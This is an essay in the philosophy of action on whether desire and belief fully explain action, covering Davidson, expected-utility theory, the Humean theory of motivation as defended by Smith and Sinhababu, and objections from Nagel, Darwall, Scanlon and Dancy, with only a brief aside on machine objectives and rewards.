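# Whether desires fully explain an agent's reasons for acting, and what this means for designing goal-directed machines

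## What it means to explain an action by a desire

A desire, in the broad sense philosophers use, is a state of wanting something to be so, and it tends to move the person who has it to bring that thing about. People often explain behaviour by desires, as when they say that someone went to the kitchen because she wanted tea. Philosophers of action study what such explanations amount to and whether every action has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) recounts that Plato and Aristotle wrote about acting on reasons, and that in the eighteenth century David Hume and Immanuel Kant held radically different views of how the faculty of reason guides conduct. In the past sixty years the debate has moved from that faculty to reasons, the considerations that guide or justify what someone does. The subject now also matters to engineers, who build machines that pursue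 goals and often describe them as wanting or preferring things.

Ruth sees a grey sky and takes an umbrella to work. She took it because she wanted to stay dry and believed it would keep her dry. This explanation seems right, but it leaves three questions open.

Philosophers disagree about whether action requires a desire. Suppose Ruth didn't care about the rain, but reached for her umbrella because she saw that turning up soaked would be inconsiderate to the client she was meeting. Some think that seeing this could be enough to move her. Others think that a desire, such as the desire to be considerate, must also have moved her, even if she never noticed it.

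A desire may not be enough to explain an action, even when combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose Ruth wants to stay dry, believes the umbrella will keep her dry, and has it within reach, but walks out without it. A stronger conflicting desire would explain why she left it. If she had no such desire, then her desire to stay dry and her belief about the umbrella did not determine what she would do.

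Suppose that Ruth doesn't mind getting wet but is recovering from pneumonia. She seems to have a reason to take the umbrella, whether or not she takes it. Someone who thinks that all reasons depend on desires must either find another desire that the umbrella would serve, such as a wish to be well, or deny that she has the reason.

These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers are independent. A philosopher can hold that every action is motivated by a desire and also that many desires give no reason to act on them.

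### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

What Ruth has reason to do depends on her normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anybody to act. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent actually acted on. The same consideration can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce it, and may also be why she does so. If she is corrupt, she may instead introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, a fact that gives her, as minister, no reason to do so.

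Ignorance also separates the two. Judith Thomson imagined a freak coincidence in which flipping the light switch at home will cause a small lightning flash next door and badly burn the neighbour. That fact seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, yet it cannot move a person who has no idea of it. (Whether such an unforeseeable fact bears on what the person *ought* to do is disputed. Some philosophers let only facts within the agent's reach count.)

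People also act on false beliefs. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moved him to kill her, but the fact that he believed in it explains the killing. Some writers therefore treat explanatory reasons as a separate kind of reason, and the distinction matters for the most influential modern account of how reasons explain actions.

### Davidson's primary reasons

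When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that a reason could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives him most of the credit for overturning that view. In the paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he holds that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have what he calls a primary reason, which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that their action is of that kind.

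Davidson's pro attitudes include wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, social conventions, lifelong traits and passing whims. A person can have a pro attitude toward an action without approving of it. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, and give in to it, without ever thinking it worth doing.

Davidson gives the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Unknown to him, he also alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing, which can be described in four ways. His desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although the flipping and the alerting are the same event. So a primary reason explains an action only under a description, because the agent must believe that the action, described in that way, has the feature he favours.

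This shows only that the action makes sense given what the agent wants and believes, and Davidson thought this left out something essential. Ruth might have two reasons for taking the umbrella. It looks like rain, and the umbrella belongs to a colleague who wants it back. Either reason would make sense of her action, but she may have taken the umbrella only because of the rain, without thinking of the colleague. Since both reasons fit the action, fit cannot distinguish the one she acted on from the other. Davidson proposed that the reason she acted on caused the action and the other did not. People can even be wrong about which of their own reasons caused an action. Someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning.

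Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that reasons explain an action by placing it in a wider pattern. For example, a driver's raised arm makes sense once we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson accepts that this redescription explains something. But the driver might know that he ought to signal, know how to do it, and still raise his arm at that moment to wave to a friend. His action would fit the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't explain why he raised his arm.

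In the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) says that Davidson's main ground for calling primary reasons causes is that nobody has a better account of the word "because". The argument would lose much of its force if somebody produced one.

Davidson also answered the objection that causes involve laws and reasons don't, since a person who gives in to a threat today may defy the same threat tomorrow. He replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A causal claim requires only that *some* law covers the two events under some description. For reasons and actions, that description may be neurological or physical, so a person's reason for giving in to a threat can cause them to do so even if no law links threats to compliance.

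Davidson did not offer a full definition. A belief and a desire that cause a movement do not always make it intentional, as he showed with a later example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken. His belief and desire have caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go on purpose. The natural fix is to require that they cause the action "in the right way", but Speaks notes that it is difficult to say what that way is.

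Later philosophers have mostly rejected another part of the account, the claim that the agent's reasons are mental states. When Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason must be the kind of thing that could favour an action. He argues that a mental state is not. Defenders reply that the content of the mental state need only correspond to the good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes Davidson's position on this point as a minority view. Rejecting it does limited damage to the rest of the account, because even if Ruth's reason was the coming rain and not her belief in it, a desire may still have been among the causes of her taking the umbrella.

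### What a desire is supposed to be

How hard it is to find a desire behind an action depends on what one counts as a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts the main theories by the feature each treats as essential:

- On action-based theories, which are the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.
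- On pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming to be so and to be displeased when it seems not to be.
- On good-based theories, it is to believe that the thing is good, or for it to appear good, much as a face can appear familiar.
- On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based theory, it is for one's attention to keep returning to what counts in favour of the thing.
- On Timothy Schroeder's theory, it is to use representations of the thing to drive reward-based learning.

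Holistic theories pick out no essential feature and require only that enough of the usual signs are present together.

Whether action needs a desire depends a good deal on which theory of desire we choose. Suppose the thought of the client does get Ruth to pick up the umbrella. On an action-based theory, whatever disposes her to pick it up can count as a desire, so "every action comes from a desire" is close to true by definition. Critics object that this theory erases the difference between wanting a thing and judging it good. On a pleasure-based theory, the same claim is empirical, and anyone who does a dreary duty without any enjoyment might refute it. Davidson's category of pro attitudes is so broad that agreeing with him about primary reasons commits us to very little on this question.

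### Beliefs and desires with numbers attached

A single desire predicts almost nothing. As Davidson observed, what looks afterwards like *the* reason was, at the time, one consideration among many, and anyone who wants to predict actions from reasons needs a way to weigh them against each other. Decision theory provides one. Its central quantity is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

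$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the value, or utility, of $o$ to the agent. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. On the usual reading, the probabilities stand for the agent's beliefs and the utilities for her desires.

Say that Ruth gives a 0.3 chance to rain. Walking to work with the umbrella is worth 8 to her in any weather. Going without is worth 10 if it stays dry, since she has nothing to carry, and 0 if she gets wet. Then

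$$EU(\text{carry}) = 0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 8 = 8$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 10 = 7$$

and she should carry it. If the forecast improves and she puts the chance of rain at 0.1, carrying still scores 8, but leaving it now scores $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Her desires are the same and her choice has changed. The switch comes at a 0.2 chance of rain, where the two acts tie.

A change of desire can also change what Ruth does. If the chance of rain is again 0.3 but she minds a soaking less, so that getting wet is worth 4, leaving the umbrella scores $0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 10 = 8.2$, and she goes without it. She still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between them have changed, so utilities must represent the sizes of those gaps as well as the order. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to measure the gaps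 with lotteries. In the original example, a value of 8 for carrying the umbrella means that Ruth is indifferent between carrying it and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a dry, unburdened walk and a 0.2 chance of a soaking. Leaving the umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.2 is the same gamble, which is why the two options tie at that probability.

On this model, an agent's beliefs and desires, expressed as probabilities and utilities, fully determine her choice except in ties. The model has no term for resolve, or for a promise Ruth made to herself last week, unless someone includes it in the utilities. If carrying the umbrella scores higher and she leaves it at home, then either someone assigned her the wrong probabilities or utilities, or she chose irrationally.

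The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as standard thinking that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses, and adds that the view is "not uncontroversial". The model assumes this view, and no calculation inside the model can support it. Whether the view is right depends largely on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices or with dispositions to choose. An agent then cannot fail to choose what she prefers, but only because of how they define the word. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, in which case someone might make the judgement and still not choose accordingly.

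Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, then there are utilities relative to which those preferences maximise expected utility. Their theorem is about how preferences relate to one another, so it does not show that anyone acts on those preferences or that people have such numbers in their heads. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* stresses that rational agents need only choose *as if* they were maximising expected utility.

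Real preferences often break the conditions anyway. In a version of a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain \$2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of \$2,500, a 66% chance of \$2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money fits both preferences. Cancel what each pair of options has in common, and the first preference requires that

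$$0.34\,U(2400) > 0.33\,U(2500) + 0.01\,U(0)$$

while the second requires the reverse. This does not refute expected utility as a standard for how people should choose, which is how most philosophers use it, though some take the example to count against the standard as well. It does make the model a poor witness on what actually moves them.

The same model has become a common way to think about machines. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject, defends expected utility as the default framework for reasoning about both sufficiently advanced AI systems and good human decisions. A machine's objective is the quantity or condition that people build, train or tell it to bring about. A reward is the score that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a system's behaviour during training. For a chess program, the objective might be to win, and the reward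 might be one point for every training game it wins. These definitions leave open whether the trained program wants to win, wants the points, or wants anything.

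## The Humean view that every action comes from a desire and a belief

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the thesis that every action requires a desire, and that a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it are enough to explain the action. Davidson's account of primary reasons is one version. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls the view "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind and notes that its most prominent contemporary defender, Michael Smith, calls it a "dogma".

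*How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a thesis that goes on to reject the Humean view, gives a simple argument for it. When Ruth picks up her umbrella intentionally, she has a purpose, which means she wants to bring something about. To act on that want, she also needs some idea of what would satisfy it. Desires and beliefs also seem to vary separately. Sinhababu (2008) points out in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if they want different things. Ruth and a colleague might trust the same forecast of rain, but the colleague likes walking in the rain, so only Ruth takes an umbrella.

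### Hume on reason and passion

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume gave two arguments that reason alone can't move anyone to act. He began by dividing all reasoning into mathematical reasoning and reasoning about matters of fact, and he thought that neither kind, nor both together, could produce a decision. For example, a merchant can add up what he owes and predict what his creditors will do if he doesn't pay, but he won't act on these conclusions unless he cares about the debt or its consequences.

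Hume also argued that passions, his word for desires and emotions, cannot be true or false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent anything. Since reason is concerned only with truth and falsity, a passion can neither agree with reason nor conflict with it. He concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions".

Reason can still affect what people want by correcting their beliefs. The philosopher Elijah Millgram gives the example of someone who wants a persimmon because he expects it to taste delicious. When he learns it is unripe, he will probably stop wanting it. But if he still wanted it, Hume would say he was making no mistake.

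Hume then applied this to morality, arguing that moral judgements do not come from reason, because they influence what people do and reason alone cannot. Many philosophers who accept that moral judgements motivate find this conclusion hard to believe. It seems that morality is objective, that moral judgements are necessarily connected to motivation, and that Hume was right about what motivation is, but these three claims appear to be inconsistent. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still regards this conflict as the central problem in the theory of ethics.

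Hume's own arguments are weaker than his reputation suggests. They assume that all reasoning is mathematical or factual and that reason is concerned only with truth. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning, which ends in a decision or an action, will deny both premises. Millgram thinks that Hume accepted them because of his theory of meaning, on which a mental state can have content or motivating force but never both. Modern Humeans reject that theory because they think that desires have content, as when Ruth desires *that she stay dry*. Most of them would also reject the arguments' conclusion that there is no practical reasoning at all, and that even working out how to get what one wants ends only in a belief.

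### Smith's argument from goals

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, offered an argument that does not depend on Hume's theory of meaning:

1. Acting for a reason is, in part, pursuing a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

It follows that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The least controversial premise is that having a motivating reason involves having a goal. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with a drunk man who keeps standing on someone's foot because he wants to hurt them and believes this will hurt them. His drunkenness explains why he thinks this is the best way to do it, but it isn't a motivating reason, because it doesn't give him a goal.

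Some critics hold that Ruth's reason is the coming rain and not a mental state. Smith now concedes that the rain motivates her in a sense, but only because of its relation to her desire and belief. He says that the rain is in the foreground of her deliberation, while the desire and belief are in the background. He adds that animals and other agents that don't deliberate have no considerations in the foreground, so only their desires and beliefs can explain what they do.

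Another difficulty concerns the belief. Smith's official formulation requires the agent to believe that by doing one thing she would do the thing she wants. Suppose someone simply wants to move her hand, and moves it. Sinhababu doubts that the belief "by moving my hand I would move my hand" plays any part in her action. He leaves open whether a desire can sometimes cause an action without any belief. This small change to the view would give desire an even larger role.

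The phrase "a state that the world must fit" comes from the idea of direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his purchases, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match them, the mistake is in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

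Smith tried to replace this picture with a description of what the two states do. Roughly, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to remain after the same perception and disposes its holder to bring *p* about. If Ruth believes that it is dry outside, she will tend to lose that belief when she sees rain on the window. If she wants to be dry and finds that she is wet, she will tend to look for shelter.

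Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this description fails. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A perception removes a belief only if the person takes the perception to be accurate, which is itself a belief. So the account either gets cases like this wrong or uses belief to explain what belief is. Sobel and Copp also describe a fair-weather fan whose desire that the 49ers do well fades whenever the team starts losing. By Smith's test, this desire looks like a belief.

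An alternative account, on which beliefs *ought* to fit the world and desires need not, still has to explain the original difference between a belief being true and a desire being satisfied, because a satisfied desire also fits the world.

I think these objections weaken Smith's argument more than they weaken the distinction between beliefs and desires. People can tell beliefs from desires without defining either, as they can tell red from orange. But Smith's conclusion follows only if "a state that the world must fit" means the same thing in both premises that contain it, and this is hard to check while the phrase is a metaphor.

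Inferring that a state the world must fit is a *desire* raises more problems. Sobel and Copp point out that intentions are arguably neither beliefs nor desires. An intention to visit Paris is also a state the world must fit, so a Humean has to either count intentions as desires or explain them in terms of desires and beliefs.

Mark Platts objected that people often do things because they think them desirable, without any apparent desire to do them. If Humeans insist that a desire was there, their claim is either wrong about our inner lives or empty. Smith replied that people can have desires they don't feel. In one example, John always buys his newspaper at a stand with mirrors and sincerely denies that he likes looking at himself. When the owner removes the mirrors, John loses his preference for the stand. This answers the objection that the claim is false, but not the objection that it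 is empty, since we still don't know what the desire adds to the thought that the action is desirable.

Some philosophers think that a single state, a "besire", can be both a belief and a desire. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* calls them "besire theorists". When Ruth sees that it would be inconsiderate to turn up soaked, perhaps seeing this is the same thing as being moved to take the umbrella.

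Smith replies that no state can have both directions of fit towards the same content. A state that was both a belief that *p* and a desire that *p* would have to tend both to disappear and to persist in response to the same perception. But Ruth's besire would avoid this contradiction because it would have two contents. It would be belief-like about what is inconsiderate and desire-like about arriving dry. Smith answers that if Ruth were depressed or exhausted, she might still judge that turning up soaked would be inconsiderate but no longer care. He thinks that if one can exist without the other, they are two separate states.

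This last step is open to doubt. A besire theorist can say that Ruth lost the besire when she became depressed and was left with an ordinary belief about the same thing. Even if some people have the belief without the motivation, others may have both in a single state.

Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it leaves much unsettled. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal, objected that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides. His argument also doesn't address where desires come from. Smith himself holds that a belief about what one would want if fully rational can produce a new desire, so although every action involves a desire, reason can supply it.

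### Sinhababu's account of desire

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, closes this gap by adding a second thesis. He agrees that action requires a desire, and that no other mental state except a belief about means is necessary. He adds that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. To avoid the charge of emptiness, he also gives a fuller account of what desires do:

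- A desire motivates its holder to do what she believes will satisfy it, more strongly the stronger the desire and the more likely the action is to succeed.
- It makes her pleased when satisfaction becomes more likely or when she vividly imagines it, and displeased in the opposite cases.
- It draws her attention to things she associates with its object. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the hum of the refrigerator.
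- Vivid images of its object, seen or imagined, make it stronger for a time.

Hume illustrated the effect of vividness with a story about Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greek fleets, and the Athenians let only Aristides hear it. He told them the plan would be very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted against it. Hume thought they might have voted differently if they could have pictured naval supremacy, because "advantage" is too general an idea to excite anyone.

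Sinhababu also distinguishes positive desires from aversions. Someone who wants a good meal is delighted to get it and disappointed to miss it, while someone who is averse to missing a flight feels relief or anxiety instead.

Sinhababu uses this account to answer an old objection, that acting from obligation feels nothing like acting from desire. Suppose a teacher has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow, and friends invite him to a party. If he is tempted, the party seems exciting and the thought of breaking his promise fills him with dread. Sinhababu holds that the teacher has a positive desire for the party and an aversion to breaking his promise, and that the two feel different because positive desires and aversions always do.

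A more dutiful teacher never considers going to the party. He still wants to go, but grading the papers seems necessary, and he acts on the calmer of the two motives. Sinhababu attributes this calm to a lack of vivid images. Obligation is an abstract idea, and someone who reliably keeps promises has no occasion to picture himself breaking one. Similarly, a person offered \$100 to jump from a fourth-story window refuses without terror. If a billionaire offered to give Doctors Without Borders \$100 million for the same jump, that person might have to consider it, and would then imagine the fall. People can also feel they have no choice when morality isn't involved. Someone who has paid for a Thursday flight feels unable to go to a party on Friday, although he has no duty to stay away.

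An opponent could explain the case of the tempted teacher equally well by a desire for the party and a belief that he ought to keep his promise. Sinhababu replies that both sides need aversions anyway to explain other behavior. A man who moves away from a swarm of bees feels anxious rather than disappointed, and no moral belief explains why. Since aversions exist and can explain the feeling of obligation, Sinhababu sees no need for another kind of motivation.

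How much this proves depends on how often there is independent evidence of the aversion. The tempted teacher's dread is some evidence. The dutiful teacher feels very little, as Sinhababu predicts, but one would expect the same if a belief alone had moved him. Sinhababu's account also predicts that if the dutiful teacher pictures his disappointed students, his calm should give way to something much more like dread. Even that would not be conclusive, because an opponent can say that his belief about what he owes them produces the dread.

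### From wanting an end to taking the means

Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard challenge the Humean view even in the cases it seems best able to explain. In Nagel's example, a thirsty person puts a coin in a vending machine. Her thirst may explain why she drinks, but Nagel asks how it can move her to put metal in a slot, even when she knows how the machine works.

Nagel and Korsgaard conclude that a rational person who desires an end takes the means partly because she recognises that she has reason to, and that the desire cannot supply this recognition. Human minds may simply work so that we take the means to our ends, perhaps because natural selection favoured creatures that did. But we can imagine a creature with the same desire and belief who isn't moved at all, or who is moved to do something she knows will be useless. She seems irrational in a way that we don't, even though a causal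 law could describe her as well as it describes us.

Humeans disagree about how to respond. Hume would deny that the strange creature is irrational, as long as her beliefs are correct. Smith accepts that she is irrational, and holds that a desire and a belief explain an action only if the agent puts them together as a rational person would. This concedes something to the critics, since rationality is now part of the explanation too.

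In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay argues that no one could desire an end and believe that something is a means to it, yet not be motivated towards that means. Nagel and Korsgaard seem to accept that to desire something is, at least in part, to be motivated towards it. Finlay argues that this motivation must be motivation to do something. Suppose a father wants his children to be happy. Their being happy isn't something he can do, so he can only be motivated to *make it so* that they are happy. But to believe that something is a means to their happiness is just to believe that it would help to make it so. Being motivated towards the end is therefore already being motivated towards whatever he believes to be the means, and he needs nothing further to motivate him towards it.

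On this account, the coin looks puzzling only because of how Nagel describes the action. If asked what she was doing, the thirsty person would probably say "getting a drink", and it isn't odd for thirst to move her to do that.

People often do nothing about their desires, so Finlay has to explain what their motivation consists of in such cases. He imagines Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, and never shows it. When Jason considers a job abroad, he finds himself counting the separation from Libby against it, and is disgusted with himself. Finlay regards this weighing as a mental step towards the desired end, and says the same of merely looking for a way to achieve it. Someone who took no such step would not be actively desiring anything, though she might still be disposed to do so.

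The argument works only if motivation is essential to desire, as Finlay acknowledges. If desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, a person could want a drink, know how to get one and not be motivated to get it, and Nagel's question would need another answer. Finlay also makes the connection necessary by making it weak, since looking for a way to get a drink falls far short of paying for one. He replies that seeking an end is progressive, so once a person has found a satisfactory means, she is still seeking the end only if she takes further steps. But other desires can stop her. If she prefers to keep her commemorative quarters, her desire for the drink then consists only in watching for another way to get one.

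Keeping the quarters is not irrational. The harder case is a person who *intends* to get the drink, has no competing desire, and still doesn't put the coin in. Many philosophers would call her irrational, but Finlay denies that any rational norm requires her to act. He agrees with Hume here, so readers who find Hume's position incredible will probably find Finlay's hard to believe too.

### What would refute the view

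On an action-based theory of desire, no observation of human behaviour could refute the claim that action requires a desire. Critics would have to attack the argument for that claim, for example by showing that a besire (a single mental state that represents the world like a belief and motivates like a desire) is possible and shouldn't count as a desire.

Sinhababu's version is easier to refute, because he presents it as a truth about human psychology and not about every possible agent. He thinks that agents with a different psychology are possible, so an alien moved by belief alone would be no counterexample. In his dissertation he states what the theory implies about beliefs in logical notation:

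$$\forall x\,\bigl(Bx \rightarrow \neg(Cx \lor Rx)\bigr)$$

Here $Bx$ means that $x$ is a belief, $Cx$ means that $x$ can cause action by itself, and $Rx$ means that $x$ can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs. A single human belief that could cause action in either way would refute the theory.

Counterexamples to the Humean view are hard to find, because a Humean can always suggest that the person had a hidden desire all along. Sinhababu's account limits this reply, since it holds that a desire should also affect feelings and attention. Suppose someone learns a fact and acts on it, although vivid images of the same outcome had never pleased or troubled her or held her attention. If learning the fact had changed none of her other desires, it would be hard to maintain that she had wanted the outcome before. Sinhababu accepts that there would be reason to reject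 his theory if people lacked the feelings it predicts, and that opponents could win by explaining the same feelings and actions at least as simply.

The Humean theory also claims that a desire and a belief are *enough* for action. If people sometimes cannot act without an intention or an exercise of will, and that state cannot be explained in terms of desires and beliefs, then the theory is false even if a desire lies behind every action.

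## The view that recognising a reason can move an agent by itself

Suppose again that Ruth doesn't mind getting wet, but takes her umbrella because turning up soaked would be inconsiderate to her client. Opponents of the Humean theory think this explanation could be complete, because recognising that reason could have moved her by itself. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* argues that people who act morally respond to reasons that exist whether or not anyone recognises them, and that becoming motivated is part of responding to those reasons properly.

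Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, argues that the Humean theory seems plausible only because its defenders pick the wrong beliefs as examples. Suppose a traveller believes the train for the airport is about to leave. This belief favours boarding if she wants to get to the airport and staying put if she wants to avoid it. But if she believes going to the airport would be *good*, that belief favours going by itself. A Humean will answer that she could believe this and still not care, since a belief can identify a goal without motivating anyone to pursue it.

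Huemer also distinguishes four kinds of motivation: appetites, emotions, concern for one's long-term interests, and judgements about what is right overall. He thinks the ordinary word "desire" covers only appetites and emotions. In that sense, a dieter who refuses chocolate cake because she knows it is bad for her is acting against her desire. If Humeans call all four kinds "desires", the claim that every action comes from a desire becomes trivial.

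### Desires that come from recognising a reason

Thomas Nagel gave the best-known version of this charge in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguished unmotivated desires, which simply arise in us, from motivated desires, which we have for reasons. Hunger is unmotivated, but if a hungry person finds her refrigerator empty and decides she wants to go shopping, that desire is motivated. We can ask why she wants to go, just as we can ask why she went.

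Her desire to shop depends on her hunger, but Nagel denied that every motivated desire depends on an unmotivated one. Suppose Ruth will move to Italy next year. She enrols in an Italian class because she will need the language, although nothing about the class attracts her now. We can say she wants her life in Italy to go well, but on Nagel's view this is true simply because the thought of her future needs moved her to enrol. The desire needn't have helped the thought to move her, and if it didn't, citing it only repeats that she was motivated.

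Nagel compared this with logic. Someone who knows that the match is off if it rains, and sees that it is raining, concludes that the match is off. We can say that she believes in the rule of inference she followed, but she didn't use that belief as a premise. If she had needed to, she would also have needed another belief to connect it to the other two, and so on forever. Nagel thought that an ascribed desire can likewise describe how a person reasons without being one of her premises.

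So Nagel can accept that a desire accompanies every action. Sinhababu says that Nagel, Stephen Darwall and John McDowell all accept this but disagree with him about where desires come from. On his reading, they reject his second thesis, that reasoning can produce a new desire only if another desire is among its premises.

A Humean can again point to people who share the same beliefs but act differently. For example, a colleague may also be moving to Italy and know that she will need Italian, but not enrol. Nagel would say that the colleague is failing to respond to a reason, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

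Sinhababu's fuller account of desire avoids the charge of triviality, since it implies that if Ruth wants to get by in Italy, she should feel some unease when she imagines being unable to talk to anyone there. But Humeans who rely on this account can no longer infer her desire from her action alone.

### A student who comes to care

In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Darwall describes a student, Roberta, who seems to acquire a desire by learning about other people's suffering. She grew up comfortably in a small town and knew only vaguely that poverty existed. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung and low wages, and whose employers use violence and other illegal means to keep out unions. The film shocks and dismays her. In the discussion afterwards, someone suggests promoting a boycott of one of the worst companies, and she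 decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets.

Darwall accepts that Roberta may want to help the workers after she sees the film. But he thinks this desire came from her vivid awareness of their suffering, and that no earlier desire has to explain it. She could already have had a general desire to relieve suffering and seen the boycott as a way to satisfy it, but he says this need not be what happened.

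Sinhababu agrees that Roberta doesn't see the workers' misery as an opportunity. He thinks she had wanted all along for people not to suffer, no matter who prevented it. Someone with that desire would be upset to learn there was more suffering than she had thought, and would be glad if a stranger ended it. Roberta's shock is therefore evidence that she already had the desire.

Darwall objects that someone who desires something is disposed to think about it and look for ways to achieve it, and Roberta had done neither. Sinhababu replies that he strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, yet most days he doesn't think about it, because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe. If he learned she was in danger, he would think about little else. Roberta's sheltered childhood could have kept her desire inactive in the same way.

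He also imagines a man called Pinkerton, who watches the same film and pictures the workers' lives just as vividly. Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated, so he looks for a summer job helping the company break the union. Pinkerton's response suggests that vivid awareness of suffering is not enough to make someone want to relieve it. But Sinhababu acknowledges that his opponents can attribute the difference between Pinkerton and Roberta to some other mental state. Darwall could say, for instance, that Pinkerton doesn't recognise the workers' suffering as a reason to help them.

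Sinhababu again argues mainly from simplicity. Both sides already need desires to explain hunger, thirst and lust, so if a desire can explain Roberta's behaviour too, he sees no need for a second source of motivation.

Humeans, however, have to attribute to Roberta a desire that she may never have shown. Her dismay doesn't establish that she had it, because Darwall can say that recognising an injustice causes dismay even without such a desire. Evidence from before the film would help more. If Roberta had always winced when a classmate got hurt, she probably did have the desire. Darwall's explanation would be more plausible if other people's pain had never troubled her, even when she saw it up close. His description of her childhood is consistent with both possibilities.

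### Setting a desire aside

T. M. Scanlon goes further than Nagel and Darwall, since on his attention-based theory people can act without a desire. Someone who has to give a friend bad news may dwell on how upset he will be rather than on the reasons for telling him, yet she still tells him. Scanlon concludes that seeing that she has a reason moves her, and he thinks the same is true even when people act on a desire.

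Sinhababu explains the example by saying that the person is averse to upsetting her friend and even more averse to leaving him ignorant. She truthfully says that she doesn't *want* to tell him, because people often use "want" only for things that attract them. Her aversion to upsetting him also explains why telling him is unpleasant. Scanlon needs a separate explanation for that, since recognising a reason and acting on it need not feel bad.

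Scanlon's other example is harder for Humeans. The chair of a philosophy department has to make a decision that affects his own interests, such as whether to hire a slightly underqualified friend. He notices that he would like to, but he sets this desire aside because he thinks it is irrelevant, without weighing it against the good of the department. Scanlon objects that if all deliberation consisted of balancing stronger desires against weaker ones, the chair would have to weigh his desire to hire his friend and find it weaker.

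A Humean can say that the chair also has a desire about his own desires, namely an aversion to letting personal interests decide official matters. Scanlon anticipates this reply and says that the aversion would then be one more desire competing with the others, and it is unclear why it should have the authority to exclude them.

Sinhababu denies that the explanation needs authority. The chair knows that his aversion is strong, so he knows that personal reasons will not lead him to hire his friend. People don't usually weigh options they know are closed to them. Hiring his friend is like something the chair would enjoy but cannot get, so he feels chagrin about it without deliberating over it.

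This explains a chair who trusts himself. But suppose another chair has given jobs to friends before and isn't sure he will resist this time. He cannot regard the option as closed, so Sinhababu's account suggests that he will feel tempted and start weighing it. Even if he does, he could still judge that friendship has no place in the decision. Sinhababu can accept that he makes this judgement, but must deny that it moves him unless he also wants to comply with it. Humeans therefore have to say that the chair is wrong if he thinks that seeing the irrelevance of his friendship was enough to make him set it aside.

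### Acting on facts

Dancy, who denies that the reasons people act on are mental states, gives an example in *Practical Reality* (2000) of a man who believes that pink rats live in his shoes. If he calls pest control, his reason is that there are rats in his shoes, but if he sees a psychiatrist, his reason is that he *believes* there are. These cases are hard to tell apart if people's reasons are always their own beliefs. Usually, people's reasons are of the first kind, which is what they believe rather than the fact that they believe it.

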